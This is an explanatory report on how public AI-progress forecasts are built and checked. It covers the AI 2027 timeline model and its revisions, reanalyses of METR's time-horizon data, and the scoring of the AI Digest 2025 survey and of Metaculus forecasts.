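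In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the project while praising titotal's critique. Mowshowitz argued that the way to get thoughtful criticism is to publish a detailed wrong answer and then improve it, and objected to titotal calling the model "bad" in the title. Others replied that AI 2027 had used gripping storytelling and a publicity campaign to win people over, so its defenders could hardly complain about a blunt title.

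### What the team changed

Lifland dated the first revision 7 May 2025, but it appeared on the website only in June, without an announcement, and Lifland apologised for this. In a note on the revision, added to *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland credits another outside critic, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. Johnson had complained that superexponential growth and AI's acceleration of research together more or less determined the result, whatever the other inputs.

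The revision moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. The biggest change, worth 13 months, was to take better account of research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. Another five months came from making superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones. Lifland also replaced the fixed 10% with a range, which moved the median by only a month. (That doesn't make the 10% unimportant, since values above and below it largely cancel out in the median.)

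Fixing the bug that titotal's backward run exposed would add nine months, moving the median to November 2029. With all the changes, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Johnson's suggestions, made with much less publicity, moved the date twice as far as titotal's.

In December 2025 the team replaced the whole model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes with a website where visitors can change the inputs, and warns that data support only some of the model's values. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the same announcement on another site, attributes its later dates largely to lower expectations of how much AI will speed up research before it can fully automate coding. The team also added a disclaimer to the old appendix that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

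Despite critics' objections to superexponential growth, Lifland raised the probability he assigned it from 45% in April 2025 to about 90% by the AXRP interview in 2026.

### One program, three forecasts

The original appendix already contained a good test of how much depends on judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic had asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, to supply their own inputs for "benchmarks and gaps". The table shows how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each thought AI would need to overcome the obstacles that remain after it masters month-long coding tasks:

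| Obstacle | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without feedback | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the central guesses** | **16.6** | **24.5** | **61.9** |
| **Median year from the model** | **2027** | **2028** | **2032** |

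A reviewer can confirm that the program produces these forecast years from these inputs, but can't show that 6 months is a better guess than 18.3 for an obstacle no AI has yet reached. Lifland arrived at the 6-month figure by combining three rough ranges. OpenAI's o3-mini calculated a combined range of about 0.8 to 45 months, which Lifland thought "seems roughly right". Lifland was candid in publishing this reasoning, which lets readers judge how far to trust the figure.

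The FutureSearch column is also a limited check on bias. If the AI 2027 team had a stake in an early date, outsiders' forecasts could show how much that mattered. FutureSearch's median was four or five years later than the team's, but it came from the same program, including the bug.

### Who looked, and why

The AI Futures Project said hundreds of people had reviewed AI 2027 before publication. According to a member of the team, almost none of them looked at the timeline appendix, which received perhaps 5% as much effort as the scenario. FutureSearch's forecasters did look at it, but the team had mainly asked them for numbers, and they didn't raise titotal's objections.

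Publishing the code made the later criticism possible, but it did not guarantee that anyone would find the flaws. *The practical value of flawed models* describes another outsider who used the program. This person distrusted superexponential growth enough to set its probability to about zero, but did not notice how strangely the curve behaved.

The team advertised a bounty programme for criticism and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, according to the AI Futures Project. Nobody had hired titotal, a physicist who did the work in spare time. titotal had been content to ignore AI 2027 until it kept spreading, helped by a YouTube video with millions of views. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and the team answered it in detail, a much better response than COMPare got from most medical journals. But the review happened because the scenario was famous. A forecast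 that a few officials read in private could have the same bugs and never attract an outside reviewer.

### Grading the first year

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted.

That number depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. To keep computing power from dominating, the team averaged within each category and then across categories, and got between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred categories because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That reason is sensible, but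 publishing a weighting rule with the scenario would have been better still.

The choice affects the forecast for later years. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. If everything after April 2025 happened at 65% of the predicted pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028.

Some individual predictions were too high and others too low. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the rise was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

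The mis-drawn graph also made the time-horizon forecast harder to score. The team reports that progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical April 2025 model run that matches the scenario's dates, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve it had published. By the standards of preregistration, the published curve better qualifies as the prediction, because it is the one readers saw in advance. The model run is a fairer test of the method, although someone had to select it afterwards.

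Some grades rest on the team's own estimates. The scenario's figure for how much AI speeds up AI research came out behind schedule mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up. An outsider can look up a company's reported revenue but would have trouble checking this estimate.

Kokotajlo had also published an earlier forecast, the 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which described AI progress year by year up to 2026 and was public more than a year before ChatGPT. AI 2027's front page cites "previous forecasting successes", presumably including this one. The date rules out hindsight, but the essay is mostly narrative, so scoring it involves the same sort of interpretation as scoring Kurzweil's predictions. It is also only one essay by one forecaster, and people may have noticed him partly because it turned out well. AI 2027 is easier to check because it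 contains more numbers, and the team has put its quantitative predictions and their outcomes in a public spreadsheet, where readers can regroup them.

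## Reanalyses of METR's time-horizon data

The AI 2027 team and titotal started from the same published METR time horizons but disagreed about how to extrapolate them. METR releases much of the data behind its horizons, and outsiders have recomputed them with other statistical methods. These reanalyses have settled some disputes about METR's measurements, but not which curve a forecaster should fit to them.

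### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first times skilled professionals, whom it pays to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it relies mostly on expert estimates.

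Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance $p$ that the model completes a task of length $t$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t=h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the model's record of passes and failures most likely. The 80% horizon, where $p=0.8$, is $h\times(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

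For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, the 50% horizon came out at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, so $\beta$ was about 0.6. That is a shallow curve. It predicts a 91% success rate on 15-minute tasks and still 37% on 30-hour ones. (An AI usually finishes much faster than a person when it succeeds.)

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR (2026) later enlarged the set of tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. Combined with the older measurements, this version gave a doubling time of 196 days, slightly less than the original seven months.

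### What outsiders can download

METR publishes its analysis code, the results of the AI runs and information about each task, including whether its length came from timing people or from an estimate. Most of the tasks are private, which makes it harder for companies to train on them. In a March 2026 technical note, METR counted 34 public tasks out of 228. At that time, the public files gave the average human time for each task but not each person's time.

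METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. As of 2025, its stated policy was to take no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it accepted free access and computing credits from them.

### Three people per task

*Against the METR graph*, by the writer Nathan Witkin, focuses on the human completion times behind METR's chart and concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". Witkin counts 286 successful human attempts at 97 tasks that make up most of the chart's range, or about three per task. METR recruited the participants mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks encouraged them to work slowly. When METR compared its own engineers with hired testers on problems from METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

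METR gave no comment before the article appeared, but around the end of 2025 a main author of the time-horizon paper answered most of these criticisms in general terms on METR's website. The researcher agreed that top engineers would be faster than the testers and that nobody should treat a single model's horizon as precise, but defended the doubling time, arguing that because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, even fairly large errors in the human times would change the slope only slightly.

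METR's long-run trend spans a factor of 10,000 in task length, or 13.3 doublings. If METR had overstated the longest tasks fivefold compared with the shortest, the true range would be a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to eight and a half. If METR had overstated every task length tenfold, the doubling time wouldn't change, but each milestone would arrive 3.3 doublings later, which is almost two years at the long-run pace.

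Witkin's argument is stronger for recent trends. The best horizon rose from about one hour in early 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, which is only 3.6 doublings. If METR had overstated the length of 12-hour tasks by a factor of two relative to one-hour tasks, one of those doublings would not be real. METR's researcher reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, raised the same concern, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

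The complaint that hourly pay rewarded testers for working slowly holds only if METR had no other task to offer them. Testers also got a bonus for succeeding, and the fastest one on each task got another. A tester who finished sooner would earn the same hourly rate on the next task, with a new chance at both bonuses.

Witkin also argued that AI models had probably seen some of the answers in training, because about a third of the tasks in the main group had public solutions. METR later recomputed the horizons without the 34 tasks it lists as public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign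 that the model had memorised them. The recalculation suggests that public solutions had little effect on most models' horizons, but Witkin counted more exposed tasks than METR did, so some may have remained.

METR's published confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and Witkin expected that allowing for uncertainty in those times would make the intervals enormous. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reports that doing so widened the intervals for individual horizons by only 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, and counting them made the horizons 28–47% longer.

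ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's stronger testers had done the harder tasks, because only METR has the necessary data. ErnestScribbler has asked for it. If the stronger testers did do the harder tasks, the recorded times would understate how much longer those tasks take than easier ones, and the estimated doubling time could be wrong.

A reader of the news site Transformer told Witkin that METR's time-horizon graph must contain some information, and suggested that he write down predictions about what better human timings would show. Witkin replied that "the proper update is zero", meaning that the graph should change nobody's mind, except for someone who still doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all. That looks too strong now that ErnestScribbler has found the doubling time to be fairly stable. Witkin said he would consider making predictions but did not commit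 to it. A dated forecast of how much the human times would shrink would have given both sides something to test.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

Late in 2025, another critic used METR's task information to count the tasks near the frontier. The best models' horizons that year were mostly between one and four hours, and the original set had just 14 tasks of that length. If an AI could do half of all such tasks, about 94% of random draws of 14 would contain between 4 and 10 tasks it could do, a success rate of 29% to 71%.

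The critic showed how this can distort a result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts on tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon came out at 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. That range had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking for safety reasons.

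METR had also published descriptions of the tasks, so a company could train its models on similar ones. In the general reply, METR's researcher said that companies can train on any task a computer can grade, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate how well AI does in ordinary work. The researcher also accepted that the shortage of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem. Time Horizon 1.1 added some, but a METR employee later conceded that Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was too long for even the larger set to measure accurately.

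Adding long tasks is slow. METR built some with Epoch AI in a project called MirrorCode, but AI models could do some of them before the set was finished.

Because the data were open, another reader could show within the same discussion that the critic was wrong on one point. METR had found that success rates fall steadily as tasks get longer, and the critic thought this pattern came almost entirely from tasks that take people under a minute. The other reader downloaded the data, removed those tasks and refitted the line. Its slope hardly changed (−0.076 per doubling of length instead of −0.072), although it explained only 51% of the variation, down from 83%. The critic admitted having judged the chart by eye.

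### A penalty left in the code

On March 3, 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its own program for fitting each model's curve. The program had been subtracting a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$ from the score it maximised. Statisticians often use a penalty like this, called regularisation, to keep a fit from following random noise too closely, but here it made every curve too shallow. A shallower curve tends to cross 50% at a longer task length when a model passes most of the tasks, so the strongest models got horizons that were too long.

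The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. The correction changed older models' horizons less, so the mistake had also slightly exaggerated recent progress.

METR didn't say who noticed the mistake when it explained it, so readers can't tell whether publishing the code helped. An outside reanalysis of data from before the correction questioned several of METR's statistical choices but didn't mention the penalty. As with AI 2027's code, outsiders could read the program but didn't necessarily find the flaw.

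METR then looked for other choices that might matter, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example because it was closest to the limit of the test:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
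| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is strange because a better record on short tasks gives a shorter horizon. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will pass nearly every very short task. When the model fails a few of them, the program flattens the whole curve to make those failures more probable, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks.

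METR also found that a version in which every model shares the same slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the version it publishes. Most reasonable alternatives gave recent models shorter horizons. METR published these findings even though they made its best-known numbers look too high, which is some evidence that it does not want to exaggerate AI progress.

All these figures are within the official uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% interval for the same model as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Using the same recorded attempts, an analyst who wanted a short horizon could defend about five hours, and one who wanted a long horizon could keep METR's twelve.

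### Four curves through the same data

Early in 2026, an outside analyst refitted METR's open data using item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty. METR treats tasks of equal length as equally hard, but the analyst let their difficulty vary and found large differences. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

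The analyst then tried four curves for how ability grows over time. In one, the horizon doubles at a steady rate. In two others, growth speeds up, and in the fourth the horizon levels off. All four matched the recorded passes and failures about equally well, with the same Brier score of 0.067, but their forecasts were very different. The levelling curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually pass any length.

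A simplified example with invented numbers shows how curves can agree about the past and part company later. Suppose that the horizon is five hours at the end of 2025 and has doubled every four months since the end of 2022. With $t$ in years since the end of 2022, add a bend of size $c$:

$$\log_2 H(t)=\log_2 5+3(t-3)+c\left[(t-1.5)^2-0.75\right]$$

Here $H$ is in hours. Setting $c=0$ gives steady doubling, $c=0.25$ gives accelerating growth and $c=-0.25$ gives slowing growth.

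| Date | Slowing | Steady doubling | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 27 seconds | 35 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Mid-2024 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 12 minutes |
| End of 2025 | 3.9 hours | 5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| End of 2026 | 15 hours | 40 hours | 104 hours |
| End of 2028 | 87 hours | 2,560 hours | 75,000 hours |

The two bent curves stay within 30% of the steady one until the end of 2025, a smaller difference than METR's error bars, which have typically been a factor of two in each direction. For the end of 2028, the three curves forecast time horizons of about two working weeks, 1.3 working years and 38 working years.

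More data about the past would narrow the range of plausible bends in the trend but wouldn't reduce it to one, because even perfect data could not rule out a bend that hasn't happened yet. If the time horizon doubles steadily until 2027, the data up to then will be the same whether the horizon later levels off or grows faster.

Open data can still rule out some curves. METR reports that an exponential fits its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. A METR researcher made a similar argument against the reanalysis, which used only Time Horizon 1.1. METR's older data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the researcher guessed that steady doubling and slightly accelerating growth would fit the whole period best.

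When the analyst added the older data and refitted all four curves, the differences in fit shrank from at most about six points to at most about three on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. The analyst still preferred to leave the older models out, because the trend has a visible kink around 2024 that no single smooth curve matches well. Either choice is reasonable, and the data can't show whether progress before the kink is a guide to progress after it.

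The analyst was less successful with the 80% horizon. The reanalysis distinguished the task length at which an AI passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time from the length at which it passes 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. Because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, the second horizon is far shorter. For one late-2025 model, the reanalysis put the first at 110 minutes and the second at 5, while METR's figure was 42. The analyst had claimed that METR was measuring the first, but withdrew the claim after METR's researcher replied that its method was closer to the second. The analyst nevertheless thought that METR's figure didn't clearly match either.

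### How a funder's view can return

A prior is what a forecaster believes before looking at the data. Suppose one forecaster is 80% confident that growth will accelerate and 20% confident that it will level off, and another holds the opposite view. If an accelerating curve and a levelling-off curve fit the data equally well, neither forecaster has reason to change their view. The first will probably publish an early date for highly capable AI and the second a late one, and rerunning either forecaster's code will reproduce the published results.

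A funder can influence the forecast by choosing between forecasters, without asking for a particular date. This is hard to detect because the chosen forecasters sincerely hold the view the funder likes.

A METR researcher notes that in the AI Futures Project's later model, changing one parameter for how sharply growth accelerates can move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2050. The researcher thinks the infinite-horizon argument for eventual acceleration is good, but says there is little data on how sharp the acceleration will be.

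Forecasters can at least state their priors. The early-2026 analyst did so in one example, which gave equal weight to two accelerating curves and assumed that automating coding requires an 80% horizon of 125 years. The resulting date was about April 2031. A reader who gives the levelling curve some weight can see at once that this date leaves it out. (The analyst also let AI coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic choose the starting assumptions for the model's other parameters, and judged them reasonable. The published code lets readers change them.)

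Forecasters can sometimes give a reason from outside the data for expecting a trend to bend. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 analysis, found that horizons were growing tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and could not keep doing so once it took a large share of their computing budgets. In November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. Growth could still slow in 2027, and critics can check the specific cause given for the prediction.

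### Longer tasks and less certain lengths

New results should eventually show which curve fits best. In the invented example, the slowing and accelerating curves differ almost sevenfold by the end of 2026. But METR was running out of hard tasks for its test just as that gap would have opened. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

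Statisticians have also questioned whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The early-2026 analyst had judged a straight line good enough for much the same relationship, but Fithian's horizons did better on proper scoring rules on data left out of the fit, which favours the newer analysis. If Fithian is right, some of the growth on the chart came from models passing through a range where longer tasks were little harder than shorter ones.

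METR published a new version of the measure on November 20, 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as longer and more open-ended. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they were shown useful, and AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results partly answer Witkin's complaint about unrealistic tasks. But the figures for how long the new long tasks take people are estimates, so they are open to his other complaint. At METR's earlier rates,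 timing three people on one 40-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000 before bonuses, and some of them would probably fail the task.

Records of real work might be a better test than longer benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's data implied. Naam inferred these horizons from another index of AI ability because METR hadn't measured them, and this adds a further source of error.

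Some of the tasks that employees give an AI may also be impossible. If a quarter of them were, even a perfect AI would succeed only 75% of the time and could never have an 80% horizon. Even so, Naam's gap is large enough to warrant caution about treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. The companies hold the records that could explain the gap.

### Access to company staff and records

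METR has had access to some of those records, but its readers mostly have not. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and it listed important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot reanalyse it as they can the time-horizon data.

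Outside evaluators also depend on company staff being free to talk to them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, said the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

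## One-year AI forecasts scored in public

We can find out which time-horizon curve is right by waiting, but not by collecting more data about the past. For a forecast about next December, the wait is short. In late 2024 the website AI Digest, run by a group called Sage, invited people to forecast eleven AI outcomes for the end of 2025. Five were benchmark scores and four were risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The other two were the revenue of AI companies and public concern about technology.

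According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. AI Digest recruited them through its Twitter account, mailing list and staff's contacts. Epoch AI, which wrote up the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If expecting fast progress distorts forecasts, the distortion should appear in this group's forecasts.

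### Forecasts and outcomes for 2025

| Question | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
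| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Five of the seven median forecasts were too low. The group mostly expected AI to overtake human workers soon, but it was, if anything, slightly too cautious about what AI would do in 2025. It also overestimated how much the public would worry.

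AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that since respondents were about right on benchmarks, one might "naively" conclude that human-level AI is on track for 2030, their median date. But respondents who expected it after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner. The difference was well within chance, so the results don't support one group's date over the other's. Forecasters who agree on next year's scores can also disagree about what those scores mean. Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla formula, has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

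The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by accident. OpenAI announced o3's score halfway through the survey, and about two-thirds of respondents answered after that. The median forecast was roughly 30 points too low before the announcement and roughly 10 points too high after it, while the median of all the forecasts was 40%. Combining forecasts is useful because opposite errors often cancel, but here the cancellation depended on how many people happened to answer before the announcement.

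Epoch was slightly puzzled that respondents overshot on SWE-bench Verified. I suspect o3 was again the reason. Some respondents reasoned from its reported 71.7%, but AI Digest later refused to count that score because it was the best of five attempts and the rules allowed only one. The miss was fairly ordinary when measured from the best eligible score in December 2024, which was 62%. The median respondent predicted a rise of 26 points from that score, and the actual rise was 19.

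AI Digest gave respondents too low a starting figure for Cybench, a hacking test. It said the best score was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected companies to withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny, but Anthropic published the 82% score used to resolve the question.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate. AI Digest's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year, which few people expected.

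Ajeya Cotra, who came third overall, forecast $17 billion. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra admits to having "completely bombed" this question and overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath.

Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 77% of the 906 valid intervals contained the outcome, with rates from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That is respectable, but only a little over a third of respondents gave intervals, and all 906 concern the same seven outcomes.

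### Judgement calls in the outcome column

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote AI 2027, was in charge of resolving the questions. For most rows in the table, someone had to choose between defensible numbers.

AI Digest had asked for the best score on the original seven RE-Bench tasks, but the question was settled with a result for Google's Gemini 3 Pro that covered only five. If the model averaged 1.13 on those five, its average on all seven could have been anywhere from 0.81, had it scored zero on the other two, to about 1.5, had it reached their estimated ceilings. Epoch adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them. The choice of result also affected people who hadn't taken the survey, because on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the question *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* listed AI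 Digest as the source for its answer.

After publication, Epoch changed the OSWorld outcome in its article from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to nearly 13. The benchmark's maintainers had also altered most of its tasks in July 2025, during the forecast year, and a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, so the outcome came from a somewhat different test than the one respondents had forecast.

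The starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI, but the outcome came from Epoch, whose own highest score for o3 was only about 18.7%. The forecasters' 40% matched an outcome that was probably too low, because Epoch had not yet corrected the benchmark's faulty problems. The opinion poll's 0.625% also depends on which months one averages, and Cotra gives 1% for December alone.

The questions about OpenAI's risk ratings were the most awkward, because OpenAI controlled both the ratings and the scale. Each asked whether a rating would rise by the end of 2025:

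| Risk | Median probability of a rise | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | 40% | None | – |

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and dropped persuasion, so the question about persuasion has no answer. The new framework also tracked biological and chemical risks differently, so AI Digest's interim report said the question about them would resolve as ambiguous. Epoch's final table, however, lists the answer as "Yes", on the grounds that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original standard.

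Either verdict is defensible, but the choice affects the score. With the question resolved as "Yes", the group's median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26 on the three resolved questions, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. If the question had stayed ambiguous, the score on the other two would have been 0.14, and the group would have looked quite skilled.

Answers to questions like these predict what a company will announce, which may differ from how dangerous its models are. Respondents knew this, and some lowered their probabilities because they expected OpenAI to underreport. A company could also determine the outcome by delaying a report until January. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had the survey in mind when it rewrote its framework, but forecasters can't stop a company from removing a term that a question depends on.

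Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he chose both the scoring method and the outcomes. Anonymity stops judges from boasting about a rank they helped decide, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether close calls favoured the judges' own forecasts. Among Lifland's colleagues who forecast under their own names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st.

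I see no sign that the close calls helped Kokotajlo and Larsen. They did worst on RE-Bench, where they had expected a higher score, so a generous resolver could have looked for a higher result. It would still be better to give the close calls to someone with no forecast in the survey and no theory of AI progress to defend.

### How Metaculus scores and resolves forecasts

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, keeps these roles further apart. Metaculus' *Question Writing* lets only the platform's administrators decide how a question resolves, not the person who wrote it. Under Metaculus' *Question Checklist*, that decision should almost always rest on something a third party publishes or on the administrators' discretion. Metaculus normally rejects a question if resolving it would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes. This keeps the work manageable, but it favours questions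 about published numbers over messier ones about AI's effects on the world.

The scoring is stricter than in most surveys. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a system built on the logarithm of $p$, the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For yes-or-no questions, the platform's Baseline score works out as

$$\text{Baseline score}=100\times(1+\log_2 p)$$

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. Like the Brier score, this score rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. Metaculus accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, and a forecaster who is wrong at either limit scores −897.

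Metaculus records the exact time of every forecast and averages a forecaster's score over the life of the question. Suppose a question is open for five days and the answer is yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then says 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, an average of +27.

A surprise release can reveal much of the answer to a question about AI, so forecasters can gain by waiting for one. Averaging scores over time limits that gain. Someone who forecast FrontierMath only after o3 appeared would have scored nothing for the days before. AI Digest addressed the same problem by also ranking people who responded before o3 separately from those who responded after.

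Metaculus compares forecasters by subtracting everyone else's average score on a question from each forecaster's own score, so nobody rises merely by picking easy questions. In tournaments, it can give less weight to questions whose answers depend on one another. It also often hides the crowd's forecast at first, because copying the crowd is an easy way to score well.

Anyone can inspect Metaculus's track record, but a single score can mislead. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, an outside analysis, reported an overall Brier score of 0.126, taken from Metaculus's website. When a reader later tried to match that score, the website gave 0.092 for what should have been roughly the same questions. The choice of when to evaluate each forecast can produce such a difference, because forecasts made just before a question closes are usually much better than those made a year earlier. Another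 reader discussed why Metaculus did worse on AI than on other subjects. If it still does, its overall record makes its AI forecasts look better than they are.

Outsiders can check some of Metaculus's work more thoroughly. Metaculus links to code and data for its spring 2026 tournament, in which AI programs competed with ten professional forecasters on 99 shared questions. The professionals' combined forecast beat that of the ten best programs by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The gap had been 20 points in the previous comparison a year earlier. Metaculus left out annulled questions and others with resolution problems, much as the persuasion question dropped out of the AI Digest survey.

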